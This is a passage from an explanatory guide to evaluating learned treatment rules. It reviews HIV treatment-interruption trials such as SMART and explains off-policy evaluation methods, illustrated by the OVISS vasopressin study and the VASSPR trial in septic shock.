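The Swiss-Spanish trial tested that idea directly, and its first results appeared two years before the simulator. *A Prospective Trial of Structured Treatment Interruptions in Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection* (Fagard, Oxenius and colleagues, 2003) reports on 133 people whose drugs had kept the virus undetectable for a median of 21 months. Participants went through the four short interruptions, then stopped treatment at week 40. The researchers counted the result as a success if the viral load was below 5,000 copies per millilitre twelve weeks later.

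Twenty-three people (17%) succeeded, and only ten (8%) still had a viral load below 5,000 at week 96. Some of them probably never needed the pauses in treatment. Before they first started treatment, 18 of the 133 already had a viral load below 5,000, compared with 25 at week 52, a difference that could be due to chance. The virus also rebounded about as high in the fifth pause as in the first, whereas it should have rebounded less each time if the pauses had worked like a vaccine.

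Of the 44 people whose viral load had exceeded 60,000 before treatment, none succeeded. Ernst and colleagues and Maes and colleagues tested their rules on the same simulated patient, whose viral load starts above that level.

The T-cell results raise particular doubts about the simulator. The median number of cytotoxic T cells that responded to HIV rose from 343 to 1,930 per million lymphocytes, so the pauses stimulated the immune system. However, people with more of these cells had worse control of the virus. The cells may still have been useful, because more virus may provoke more of them. But a high count is a poor sign of success, and the reward behind the HIV formula consists almost entirely of that count.

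Fagard and colleagues saw no AIDS-related illness, but thirty people left the cycles because eight weeks of renewed treatment had not brought their virus back below 50 copies. Two people developed fever, skin lesions and a sore throat as their virus levels rose sharply, and one participant probably infected someone else.

The trial had no group on continuous treatment and tested only one fixed schedule. A schedule that responds to the patient's condition, as the learned one does, might have done better. Most participants had also started treatment long after infection, unlike the Berlin patient. For these reasons, Jeffreys (2003), writing for the Treatment Action Group, overstated the result in thinking it signalled "the end of an entire field of HIV research".

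SPARTAC, a later randomised trial, studied people who started treatment within about six months of infection. *Plasma HIV Viral Rebound following Protocol-Indicated Cessation of ART* summarises its main result. Compared with no early treatment, a 48-week course delayed the point at which people's CD4 count fell to 350 or they started long-term treatment. The delay was not significantly longer than the 48 weeks they had already spent on the drugs. A 12-week course made no significant difference.

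### The SMART study

SMART (Strategies for Management of Antiretroviral Therapy) had the more modest aim of reducing side effects by giving patients drugs only when their CD4 count was low. El-Sadr, Lundgren and colleagues (2006) reported the results in *CD4+ Count-Guided Interruption of Antiretroviral Treatment*.

The rule was to stay off treatment until the CD4 count fell below 250 cells per microlitre, then take the drugs until it rose above 350. Between those values, patients continued whatever they were already doing, so small fluctuations didn't switch treatment on and off. Doctors confirmed a count above 350 with a second test before stopping the drugs, and could restart them early if symptoms such as oral thrush appeared.

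The thresholds looked safe. The investigators had based them on published links between CD4 counts and the risk of illness. According to *Clinical Progression Rates by CD4 Cell Category*, they also left a margin above 200, the count at which guidelines then recommended treatment.

Between January 2002 and January 2006, the investigators randomly assigned 5,472 people in 33 countries to this rule or to continuous treatment. All had a CD4 count above 350, with a median of 597. The primary outcome was opportunistic disease or death from any cause. The investigators sized the trial to detect a 17% reduction in this outcome in the interruption group. They planned to continue until 910 people had reached the outcome, which they expected to take at least six years.

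On 10 January 2006, an independent safety board recommended ending enrolment early because interrupting treatment was causing harm and was very unlikely to prove better than continuous treatment. The next day, the investigators stopped enrolling and advised everyone in the interruption group to restart treatment. Participants had been in the trial for 16 months on average. Those in the interruption group had taken drugs for 33% of that time, compared with 94% in the continuous group.

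| Outcome | Interruption (2,720 people) | Continuous treatment (2,752 people) | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic disease or death | 120 | 47 | 2.6 (1.9 to 3.7) |
| Death from any cause | 55 | 30 | 1.8 (1.2 to 2.9) |
| Serious opportunistic disease | 13 | 2 | 6.6 (1.5 to 29.1) |
| Major cardiovascular, kidney or liver disease | 65 | 39 | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.5) |
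| Other potentially life-threatening symptoms | 173 | 148 | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.5) |

The hazard ratio of 2.6 means that opportunistic disease or death occurred about 2.6 times as fast with interruption as without it. The rates were 3.3 and 1.3 events per 100 person-years, respectively. Roughly one extra person became ill or died for every 50 who followed the rule for a year.

The heart, kidney and liver results surprised the investigators. According to *CROI*, aidsmap's report from the conference where they first presented the trial, they had expected these complications to be more common on continuous treatment because doctors usually blamed them on the drugs. Opportunistic disease, which the CD4 thresholds were meant to prevent, caused only 8% of the deaths. In the interruption group, the most common known causes were cancers not linked to AIDS, with 11 deaths, and cardiovascular disease, with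 seven. The investigators could not determine the cause of another 15.

Interrupting treatment did the most harm to patients who were doing well on it. The hazard ratio was 4.0 among patients whose drugs had kept their viral load at 400 or below when they joined, and 1.2 among those who were taking drugs but had a higher viral load. Both kinds of patient did about equally badly with interruption, but those with suppressed virus did much better if they stayed on their drugs.

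#### The adjusted ratio of 1.5

El-Sadr and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how much of the harm was due to lower CD4 counts and higher viral loads. The model compared people in the two groups who had similar recent test results. Adjusting for the latest CD4 count lowered the hazard ratio from 2.6 to 1.7, and also adjusting for the latest viral load lowered it to 1.5 (confidence interval 1.0 to 2.1). Much of the harm therefore seems to have come through those two changes.

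The best estimate of the rule's danger is still 2.6, not the adjusted 1.5, because following the rule made CD4 counts fall and viral loads rise. The adjusted comparison is also less reliable, because it groups people by results that came after randomisation, and the people it compares may differ in other ways.

In *Inferior clinical outcome of the CD4+ cell count-guided antiretroviral treatment interruption strategy*, Lundgren, Babiker and colleagues looked more closely at when the harm occurred.

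| Latest CD4 count | Events per 100 person-years, interruption | Events per 100 person-years, continuous treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Below 350 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| 350 or above | 2.3 | 1.0 |

The interruption group spent 31% of the time with CD4 counts below 350, compared with 8% for the continuous group. That difference alone would have raised the interruption group's event rate. If its members had become ill at the continuous group's rate within each CD4 range, they would have had about 2.1 events per 100 person-years. They had 3.4, so more than half of the excess over the continuous group came from higher rates at similar CD4 counts.

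At CD4 counts above 350, where the rule called for stopping the drugs, the interruption group had more than twice the event rate. Lundgren and colleagues attribute this difference to the group's higher viral loads. The rule's only laboratory inputs were measures of CD4 cells, so it could not respond to a rising viral load. Anyone reading the rule could have seen this omission, but it took the trial to show how much leaving out viral load mattered.

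#### After patients restarted treatment

*Inflammation, Coagulation and Cardiovascular Disease in HIV-Infected Individuals* reports that the investigators continued to follow participants until July 2007. After the advice to restart treatment, the hazard ratio for opportunistic disease or death fell from 2.5 (slightly below the original 2.6) to 1.4. The confidence interval for the later ratio was 1.0 to 2.0, so some excess risk probably remained.

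Restarting treatment after a pause may not quickly restore a patient's immune system. Six months after restarting, 90% of people had a viral load of 400 or below, but their CD4 counts were still 140 below where they had been at the start of the trial. The investigators attributed the remaining risk to this slow recovery and to participants who had not restarted at all.

### How far SMART counts against the formula

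SMART tested a CD4 threshold, not √E′ / ln(T₁′). The simulated patient, with a CD4 count of 164, would not have been eligible for the trial, and under its rule they would have received drugs straight away. The formula also has a different aim, which is to build up cytotoxic T cells until the patient no longer needs drugs. SMART's results don't show whether a schedule chosen for that purpose would do more or less harm.

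The learned schedule builds up cytotoxic T cells by keeping people off treatment for long periods while the virus multiplies, and the trial undermines the premise that this is safe. Maes and colleagues do not show the schedule that their formula produces, but it could not score so highly without the same build-up. Even the "healthy" state has a viral load of 415, just above the 400 that Lundgren and colleagues used to separate controlled from uncontrolled virus. Many people above that threshold had far more virus, so we can't tell from these results whether 415 is dangerous, but they are a reason to check before calling the state healthy.

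SMART also shows that a rule can be easy to read and still harm patients. Its rule was short, used a routine blood test, rested on published evidence and seemed plausible to many experts. According to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, some pilot studies had suggested that CD4-guided treatment interruption was a reasonable way to limit both drug toxicity and illness from HIV. The harm became clear only when the investigators compared illness and death in two randomised groups.

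Maes and colleagues published the formula in 2012, more than five years after the full SMART results appeared in print. Their 30 references do not include SMART, and the only one whose title mentions HIV is the paper that introduced the simulator. *Optimized Look-Ahead Tree Policies* (2012), another computing paper that uses the simulator, describes the problem as a real-world application in which the right drugs at the right times "will eventually bring the patient into a healthy state".

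The omission matters when Maes and colleagues suggest that their formula may interest the medical community, because a clinician would need to know that the largest trial of interruption had ended early. It does not affect the comparison between algorithms, which are all tested on the same equations. A committee can catch this kind of gap by searching for trials of the treatment itself as well as papers about the algorithm.

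### Other ways to time the breaks

Trivacan, a trial in Côte d'Ivoire, also tested interrupting treatment based on CD4 count. NEJM Clinician writes that Trivacan and SMART together "dashed hopes" that this approach would be the safest way to treat HIV. Another group in Trivacan took two months off after every four months on treatment. *Randomized Trial of Time-Limited Interruptions of Protease Inhibitor-Based Antiretroviral Therapy* reports that this group did not do unacceptably worse than people on continuous treatment, though it did not match them on every measure.

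Staccato gave a more favourable result. Its participants paused treatment while their CD4 counts were high and restarted at 350, a more cautious threshold than SMART's 250. Patient Care Online's *HIV Drug Holidays Get New Support* (2006) reports that interruption reduced drug use without affecting control of the virus. But Staccato had about 430 participants, less than a tenth as many as SMART, so it could have missed a difference of two events per 100 person-years. The reported finding also concerns control of the virus, whereas the harm in SMART was illness or death.

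Much shorter breaks, of two or three days, are meant to end before the virus can return, and some drugs remain in the blood for most of that time.

The length of the break matters. A 2003 randomised trial of week-long breaks, cited on the trial-listing website Syfrah, was titled *Failures of 1 week on, 1 week off antiretroviral therapies*. The BREATHER trial later tested five days on and two days off in children and young adults taking efavirenz, one of the long-lasting drugs. QUATUOR tested four days on and three off in adults. Over 48 weeks, both schedules suppressed the virus about as well as daily treatment. BREATHER Plus has since tested the weekend break in adolescents in Africa taking dolutegravir, a newer drug.

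These results don't justify the HIV formula. Participants already had suppressed virus, took combinations of drugs and followed a fixed schedule. Their doctors were trying to prevent the rise in virus that the simulated patient needs. "Interruption" can therefore refer to treatments with opposite aims, and evidence that a two-day break is safe cannot support a rule that stops the drugs for months.

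### Interruption today

Doctors now advise people with HIV to start treatment whatever their CD4 count and to continue it without planned breaks. The aidsmap glossary states that treatment interruptions are not recommended. In a later randomised trial of people with CD4 counts above 500, those who started treatment at once had fewer serious illnesses than those who waited until their counts fell to 350. However, some specialists offer treatment on four or five days a week to selected patients whose virus is well controlled and who are monitored regularly.

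*Temporal trends of time to antiretroviral treatment initiation, interruption and modification* reports that about one in ten patients in an Australian cohort interrupted treatment each year before the SMART trial, and that the rate has since fallen by about 80%. The study cannot prove that SMART caused the fall, because the drugs also became easier to take.

Longer pauses are now used mainly in HIV cure research. Someone who receives an experimental vaccine while taking HIV drugs will usually have an undetectable viral load whether or not the vaccine works, so researchers stop the drugs and watch for the virus to return. They call this an analytical treatment interruption. *Antiretroviral Therapy Interruption (ATI) in HIV-1 Infected Patients*, a 2020 review, notes that many earlier studies used longer pauses and looser entry criteria, which makes their risks hard to compare with those of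 newer trials.

The review also says that researchers cannot fully measure how much virus remains in a person's reservoirs, or where it is, so they cannot reliably predict how a pause in treatment will affect that person, whatever CD4 threshold they use. When the virus returns, it may cause fever, rash and swollen glands, which usually resolve soon after treatment resumes. Study participants accept those risks, under close monitoring, to help answer a research question, whereas a patient whose doctor follows a treatment rule expects to benefit from it.

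## Checking a claimed benefit in patient records

In the SMART study, investigators assigned patients at random to a rule or to continuous treatment, so they could compare how many in each group became ill or died. Most learned rules have never guided care. Their developers can only use records of patients whose doctors chose the treatment, and estimate how similar patients would have fared under the rule. Computer scientists call this off-policy evaluation because the data come from the doctors' own policy rather than the one being evaluated.

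### Patients who happened to follow the rule

Suppose a rule recommends drug A for everyone with poor kidney function, and doctors gave A to a quarter of such patients. Only the patients who received A provide direct evidence of what the rule would achieve in this group. The usual method therefore gives each of them a weight of four, so that they represent the whole group, and gives patients who received another drug a weight of zero.

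Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, set out the standard formula for repeated decisions. At each decision, the developer calculates this fraction:

probability that the rule gives the treatment the patient received ÷ probability that doctors gave that treatment to a patient in that state

A patient's importance weight is the product of the fractions for all their decisions. If the rule picks a single treatment at each decision, the top of each fraction is 1 when the patient received that treatment and 0 when they did not. One departure from the rule therefore makes the whole weight zero, even if every other treatment followed the rule.

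The number of usable patients falls quickly with each added decision. If doctors agree with the rule 70% of the time at each of ten decisions, 2.8% of patients (0.7¹⁰) follow it throughout.

| Agreement at each decision | Patients per 1,000 who follow the rule for 5 decisions | For 10 decisions | For 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 590 | 349 | 122 |
| 70% | 168 | 28 | 1 |
| 50% | 31 | 1 | 0 |

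The table assumes that agreement at one decision is unrelated to agreement at the next. Doctors tend to be consistent, so more patients may match in practice, but the pattern is the same.

With 70% agreement at ten decisions, each of the 28 patients has a weight of about 35. The simplest estimate of the rule's value adds up weight × total reward and divides by all 1,000 patients. This can go badly wrong by chance. If every patient scored exactly 1 and 40 patients happened to match instead of 28, the estimate would be 1.42. Weighted importance sampling avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights:

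estimated value = sum of (weight × total reward) ÷ sum of weights

In the example, this gives exactly 1 no matter how many patients match. The weighted version is slightly biased, but its results usually vary much less.

Nobody records the probability that a doctor would choose a treatment, so developers estimate it with a model of doctors' past choices. Small errors in that model multiply across decisions. If it understates the probability by a tenth of its true value at each of ten decisions, the patient's weight is almost three times too large. *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues, 2024) compared such models in four diseases. Readable models predicted doctors' choices much less well when they ignored the patient's history, but adding a few recent facts and summaries of earlier care made them competitive with opaque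 models.

### Effective sample size

Even the 28 matching patients may provide less information than their number suggests, because some weights can be much larger than others. The effective sample size measures this:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

If all 28 patients have equal weights, the effective sample size is 28. Suppose instead that 27 patients have a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 10, because that patient received a treatment doctors rarely chose. The weights add up to 37 and their squares to 127, so the effective sample size is 37² ÷ 127, or about 11. The last patient accounts for 27% of the estimate, so whether that one person lived or died would change the estimated survival rate by 27 percentage points.

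A developer who has computed the weights can calculate this in a spreadsheet. Even if the result is large, the estimate may be wrong, because the weights may come from a poor model or leave out an important fact about the patients.

### Predicting outcomes instead

Developers can avoid weights by modelling the outcome. They fit a model that predicts patients' outcomes from their state and treatment, use it to predict how each patient would do on the treatment the rule recommends, and average the predictions. This is called model-based estimation, and one common form is g-computation. With repeated decisions, developers usually also have to predict how the patient's state changes after each treatment, which amounts to building a simulator from the records. Every patient contributes to the estimate, but where few patients received the recommended treatment, the model has to extrapolate.

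Hruza, Sjölander and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of clinical utility in emulated clinical trials*, compared the two approaches on simulated patients who faced one choice among three treatments. In one setting, the rule was exactly as good as usual care, so the correct difference was zero. With 200 patients, the weighting estimates were wrong by nine percentage points on average, and their 95% confidence intervals contained zero in only about 30% of runs. With 2,000 patients, the average error fell to 0.1 points. A model-based estimate that used the right equation was accurate at both sample sizes. When they deliberately used a wrong equation, one model-based estimate was off by nine points even with 2,000 patients, and its confidence intervals almost never contained the correct value.

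Doubly robust estimation starts with the outcome model's predictions and uses the weighted patients to correct them. Suppose the model predicts 80% survival under the rule, but among patients who followed the rule, the weighted survival rate was five percentage points lower than the model predicted for them. The corrected estimate is 75%. With enough data, the result is right if either the outcome model or the model of doctors' choices is right. It can be wrong if both models are wrong, and it becomes unreliable when hardly anyone followed the rule.

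A committee can ask for estimates from more than one method, because a large disagreement means at least one model is wrong. Hruza and colleagues found such a disagreement in the records of 1,966 Danish patients with rheumatoid arthritis, an autoimmune disease of the joints. They compared an opaque learned rule with usual care and with a one-line rule based on treatment guidelines: give a biologic drug when C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, is at least 10 mg per litre. The learned rule was no better than usual care. The guideline rule led to less inflammation than usual care and did at least as well as the learned rule by either method.

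This result is encouraging for a readable rule, but the evidence is limited. Only 124 patients had received a biologic, and more than half of them had a C-reactive protein level below 10, so fewer than 62 had a level at which the guideline rule recommends one. Hruza and colleagues also built the learned rule mainly as a demonstration. Their comparison with usual care is still worth copying. Doctors use information that the database lacks, so even the best possible rule based on recorded data can do worse than they do.

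### What the records leave out

All these estimates can be wrong if the records omit something that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Statisticians call this unmeasured confounding, and it can make a useless treatment look effective.

Suppose 200 patients have septic shock, in which an infection causes dangerously low blood pressure, and each has an abscess that a surgeon needs to drain. Some teams generally work quickly, so they drain the abscess promptly and also tend to be early in starting vasopressin, a hormone that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. The database records when vasopressin was started but not when the surgeon operated. Suppose also that vasopressin has no effect on survival, and that 20% of patients die after prompt drainage and 40% after late drainage.

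| | Prompt drainage | Late drainage | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early vasopressin | 14 of 70 die | 12 of 30 die | 26 of 100 die |
| Later vasopressin | 6 of 30 die | 28 of 70 die | 34 of 100 die |

In the last column alone, vasopressin appears to save eight lives. The bias can also be in the opposite direction. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* notes that the sickest patients receive blood-pressure drugs soonest, which can make early treatment look harmful.

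It can be hard to separate the effect of following a rule from the effect of how sick the patients were. In *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, de Nadal (2026) reports on 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin once the dose of norepinephrine, the usual first drug, reached 0.25 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min). In-hospital mortality was 31% among patients whose care followed the protocol and 53% among the rest. But the published percentages imply that 63 of the 98 patients in the first group counted as following the protocol only because they never needed that much norepinephrine and never received vasopressin. At least 38 of the 57 patients in the other group did need that much. The difference in mortality remained after de Nadal adjusted for several measures of severity, but de Nadal warns that it may not be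 causal.

#### Three checks for confounding

An E-value is the minimum strength that an unmeasured factor would need to explain away a result. The factor must be linked to both the treatment and the outcome at least that strongly. To calculate it, take the ratio of the two death rates, with the larger on top, and call it R:

E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1))

In the abscess example, R is 34 ÷ 26, or 1.31, and the E-value is 1.9. Prompt drainage was 2.3 times as common among patients who received early vasopressin, and late drainage doubled the risk of death, so drainage was strong enough that it could account for the apparent benefit. The E-value does not show whether such a factor exists, so a clinician has to judge that from what the database leaves out.

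A negative control is an outcome that the treatment cannot affect. Early vasopressin, for example, cannot affect how many bedsores a patient had on arrival in intensive care. If patients who received it early had fewer, they were probably healthier or better cared for to begin with. The control is useful only if the suspected confounder would affect it too.

Researchers can also repeat the analysis in a smaller group, such as patients for whom either choice would have been reasonable. This excludes patients whose doctors had an obvious but unrecorded reason for the choice. If the benefit disappears in this group, the original finding is suspect, although the group may also be too small to show a benefit.

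### OVISS: a learned rule for vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues used most of these methods in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), one of the largest evaluations of a learned treatment rule. In this study, called OVISS, they developed a rule for when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine. They trained it on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

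The researchers divided each patient's stay into hours, up to 120. The state included blood pressure, laboratory results, organ support and other measurements, and the action was to start vasopressin or wait. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal on a critical-care website, the algorithm was fitted Q iteration, which Ernst and colleagues had used for HIV.

The learned rule started vasopressin in far more patients than doctors did, and usually when they were less ill.

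| In the 10,217 external patients | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose, µg/kg/min | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median lactate, mmol per litre (rises in severe shock) | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Median organ failure score, from 0 to 24 | 9 | 7 |

The rule scored an estimated 31 more reward points per patient than doctors' decisions under weighted importance sampling (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In the 628 California patients, the difference was 15 points (−48 to 129). Points are hard to interpret, so Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared deaths. They checked hour by hour whether the doctor's action matched the rule's, adjusting for the patient's condition and weighting for the chance of treatment. The adjusted odds ratio for death in hospital was 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) when the actions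 matched. The odds are the number of patients who die divided by the number who survive. If the ratio applied to the whole hospital stay and reflected cause and effect, mortality would fall from about 41% to 36%.

#### How many patients followed it

The rule differed so much from practice that few patients' treatment matched it throughout. Doctors gave vasopressin to 2,362 of the patients for whom the rule recommended it, but started it in the same hour as the rule for only 338 (14%). If those 2,362 were all external patients, as the surrounding figures suggest, about 500 others never received vasopressin and were never recommended it. In total, treatment matched the rule throughout for roughly 850 of 10,217 patients. Another 6,500 never received the vasopressin that the rule recommended.

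Kalimouttou and colleagues do not give an effective sample size in the main article. Their hourly analysis of deaths uses more of the data, because a patient can match in one hour and not in the next, but it still depends on weights. The Bottom Line notes that the researchers capped the largest weights and asks how many they had to cap, since capping introduces bias. It also points out that fitted Q iteration can, without penalty, select actions that no doctor took in a given state.

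#### The comparison with simple rules

Three one-line rules for starting vasopressin did significantly worse than doctors' actual decisions. One was to start it when lactate exceeded 4, another when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 µg/kg/min, and the third when blood pressure was still low at least 12 hours after shock began. At first, this seems to favour the opaque model over readable rules.

The simple rules were a weak comparison, however. Three-quarters of the patients who received vasopressin had started it by the time norepinephrine reached 0.69, so a threshold of 0.7 is very late. In *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to appraising such studies, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) suggest fairer thresholds, such as lactate above 2, norepinephrine above 0.25 or six hours of shock. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell whether a simple rule, such as starting vasopressin when norepinephrine reaches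 0.2, would work as well as the model.

Kalimouttou and colleagues ranked the measurements behind the model's recommendations using Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs. Time since shock began, organ failure score, norepinephrine dose and lactate ranked highest, but the ranking does not give a threshold for starting the drug.

#### Confounding and the choice of reward

Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46. Murray and colleagues conclude that fairly small unrecorded differences between patients could influence the result. The records did not include the source of infection or when doctors brought it under control, the kind of factor in the abscess example. The same calculation for 0.91, the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect, gives only about 1.27.

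To create a false benefit, an unmeasured confounder would have to make agreement with the rule more likely and death less likely, as prompt drainage could. Kalimouttou and colleagues write that it would have to increase both agreement and mortality, but such a factor would hide a benefit.

The two negative controls showed no significant association, but neither is a very strong test. One tested whether matching care was linked to dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. Better surgery or faster antibiotics would not affect that either, so the control could not detect confounding by them. The other tested a rule of starting vasopressin in every patient two hours after shock began. That rule might affect survival if early vasopressin works, so it is a strange choice for a negative control.

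In restricted cohorts, the benefit was similar among patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin, but absent among patients for whom it did not and among those whose doctors had started vasopressin within 12 hours. In the Pittsburgh hospitals, adding facts about the hospital and intensive care unit to the analysis gave an odds ratio of 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01), which is compatible with no benefit.

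The result also lost statistical significance when the analysis used two-hour steps or gave equal weights to the parts of the reward. The original reward subtracted 20 points for a death and added one for each hour of survival, along with points for improvements in blood pressure and other measures. According to The Bottom Line, before the points for improvements are added, a patient who dies after 44 hours scores the same as one who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours.

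Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 weakened the odds ratio to 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). With hourly steps, a death five days away keeps 30% of its weight at 0.99 but only 0.2% at 0.95, although Murray and colleagues consider that both values strongly emphasise the long term. The weaker result is therefore less worrying than it looks, because later deaths had little influence on the second rule.

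### Beside the randomised trials

Earlier trials give little reason to expect such a large benefit. VASST compared vasopressin with norepinephrine in 778 patients who were already receiving norepinephrine and found no overall difference in survival. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports a possible exception. Among patients on less than 15 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute, 26.5% of those given vasopressin died within 28 days, compared with 35.7% of those not given it. For someone weighing 75 kg, that limit is 0.20 µg/kg/min, the median dose at which the learned rule starts vasopressin. But the evidence that the effect differed between milder and more severe shock was weak (P = 0.10).

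VASST also started treatment late, on average about 12 hours after patients met the entry criteria, according to NEJM Clinician. The VANISH trial started vasopressin earlier, but the drug did not reduce overall mortality there either, although *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* links its earlier use in that trial to less need for dialysis and similar kidney support. Murray and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the risk of death with vasopressin and related drugs was 0.95 times the risk without them (0.87 to 1.04).

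A later trial, VASSPR, directly tested when to start vasopressin. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, describe how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated monthly between two readable rules. One rule was to start vasopressin when the dose of norepinephrine or its equivalent reached 0.1 µg/kg/min, and the other was to start it at 0.4. The trial randomized which rule each hospital used first.

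HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) reports results for 3,959 patients. Within 28 days, 31.8% died under the lower threshold for starting vasopressin and 33.0% under the higher one, which was not a significant reduction. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the lower threshold runs from four fewer deaths per 100 patients to two more, assuming groups of equal size and ignoring the grouping of patients by hospital.

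The trial changed when clinicians started vasopressin. The median dose before vasopressin began was 0.14 under the lower threshold and 0.34 under the higher one, close to the 0.20 and 0.37 in OVISS. The trial's result therefore casts doubt on the simplest interpretation of OVISS, that starting vasopressin at lower doses saves many lives.

It does not refute the learned rule, which also uses time, lactate and organ failure. Among patients whose care the thresholds were most likely to change, 68% received vasopressin under the lower threshold and 43% under the higher one. Adopting the learned rule would increase vasopressin use more, from 31% to 87%, so a trial of the rule might show a larger effect, whether beneficial or harmful. The patient records gave good reason to run a trial, but they were not a substitute for one.

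### Staying close to what doctors already do

Matsson and colleagues propose a way to learn treatment rules that are easier to evaluate. They fit decision trees that predict doctors' choices, and the rule then recommends the most common choice for each kind of patient. This guarantees that some patients in the data received the recommended treatment. The rule is also readable if the trees are small, although the researchers allowed trees up to nine levels deep.

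The researchers tested the idea on 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, who had eight treatment options, and 11,482 with sepsis, whose doctors chose among 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. For arthritis, the reward was 10 minus a disease activity score, on which 10 separates low from moderate activity. For sepsis, it was +100 for survival and −100 for death. They repeated the procedure on 50 random splits of each dataset and evaluated the rules on patients not used to learn them.

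| Rule | Arthritis: value | Arthritis: effective sample size | Sepsis: value | Sepsis: effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual choices | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common choice | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| One of the three most common | −0.5 | 639 | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best past outcome among the three most common | 3.2 | 17 | 85.3 | 7 |
| Four reinforcement learning methods | −1.8 to 0.0 | 3 to 7 | 67.3 to 89.3 | 2 to 19 |
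| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 1.6 |

In sepsis, random treatment has the highest estimated value, 97.9. This implies that about 99% of patients would survive if a computer chose their fluids and drugs at random, compared with 86% under their doctors. But the effective sample size is below two, so the estimate depends on the equivalent of fewer than two patients, who happened to survive. One of the reinforcement learning rules, with a value of 89.3, has an effective sample size of 1.7, so its estimate is no more reliable.

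In arthritis, following the most common choice did better than doctors' actual choices, lowering the average disease activity score from 11.1 to 9.3. The middle half of its values across the 50 splits ran from 0.4 to 0.8, far from the values for usual care. In sepsis, the gain was about one extra survivor per 100 patients, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 66.8 to 82.9, a range that includes the value for usual care. Even following the most common choice left an effective sample size of only 64 out of 2,297 in sepsis, because patients faced about six decisions with 25 options each.

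Allowing any of the three most common choices raises this to 629 and makes the rule easier to evaluate, but partly because the doctor still has to choose among the three.

#### What the trade costs

The treatment most doctors choose may look better than it is. Doctors often choose an unusual treatment because the usual one has failed or would be unsafe. If the records omit the reason, these patients' poor outcomes are attributed to the unusual treatment, so a rule that avoids it appears to help. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured confounders could remain, and warn that these confounders could inflate the estimates for rules that also use past outcomes.

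A rule of this kind also cannot recommend a treatment that most doctors overlook. In the decades when surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, it would have recommended the most common operation. The method would recommend vasopressin only where most doctors already gave it, so it could not have produced a rule that treated 87% of patients. This limitation looks less serious after VASSPR than it would have in 2025.

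The trade-off makes sense when doctors treat similar patients differently for no good reason and the aim is to make care more consistent. It is a poor way to look for a new treatment strategy, which requires departing from current practice. Developers who do this should expect the records to provide little evidence about the result.

### Figures to ask for

A treatment rule with a good average outcome can still harm some patients. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with four patients and two decisions. Choosing surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but surgery is worse than medication in half of the individual decisions. Using surgery only the first time lowers the total to 29 and halves the harm. Real records show only the outcome of the treatment a patient received, so estimating individual harm requires a further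 assumption about how that outcome relates to the one the other treatment would have produced. A committee can at least ask for results and side effects to be reported separately for different groups of patients.

The table lists effective sample size first because the other figures are hardly worth discussing when it is very small. None of the checks can rule out a strong unrecorded confounder.

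| Figure | What a good answer would rule out |
|---|---|
| Effective sample size, and how many patients followed the rule throughout | An estimate based on a handful of people |
| Largest patient's share of the total weight, and the number of capped weights | A result that depends on one patient or on the capping |
| Predicted and actual frequencies of doctors' choices | Large errors in the weights from a poor model of those choices |
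| Values of usual care, current guidelines, a sensible one-line rule and random treatment, by the same method | A method that favours almost any rule, or an opaque model that adds nothing to a simple threshold |
| Weighted, model-based and doubly robust estimates | A benefit that appears with only one method |
| E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect, with a list of known factors missing from the data | A weak confounder as the whole explanation |
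| A negative control that the suspected confounders would affect | A general advantage in health or care among patients who followed the rule |
| Results with other reasonable rewards and time steps | A benefit that depends on one technical choice |
| Deaths and side effects by age, severity and other relevant groups | Large harm to one of those groups behind a good average |

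## Explaining a rule to clinicians and testing whether they understand it

A rule's effect on patients depends partly on whether doctors and nurses accept, change or ignore its advice. Researchers studying these responses measure four outcomes. The table illustrates them with the SMART rule, which restarts HIV drugs when the CD4 count falls below 250 and stops them when it rises above 350.

| Outcome | What a researcher might ask a clinician |
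|---|---|
| Liking the rule | How clear is this rule, from 0 to 10? Would you use it? |
| Predicting its advice | A patient off the drugs has a count of 240. What does the rule recommend? |
| Spotting its errors | The software tells this patient to stay off the drugs. Do you accept? |
| Making better decisions | What would you prescribe? (Some clinicians see the rule's advice and others do not.) |

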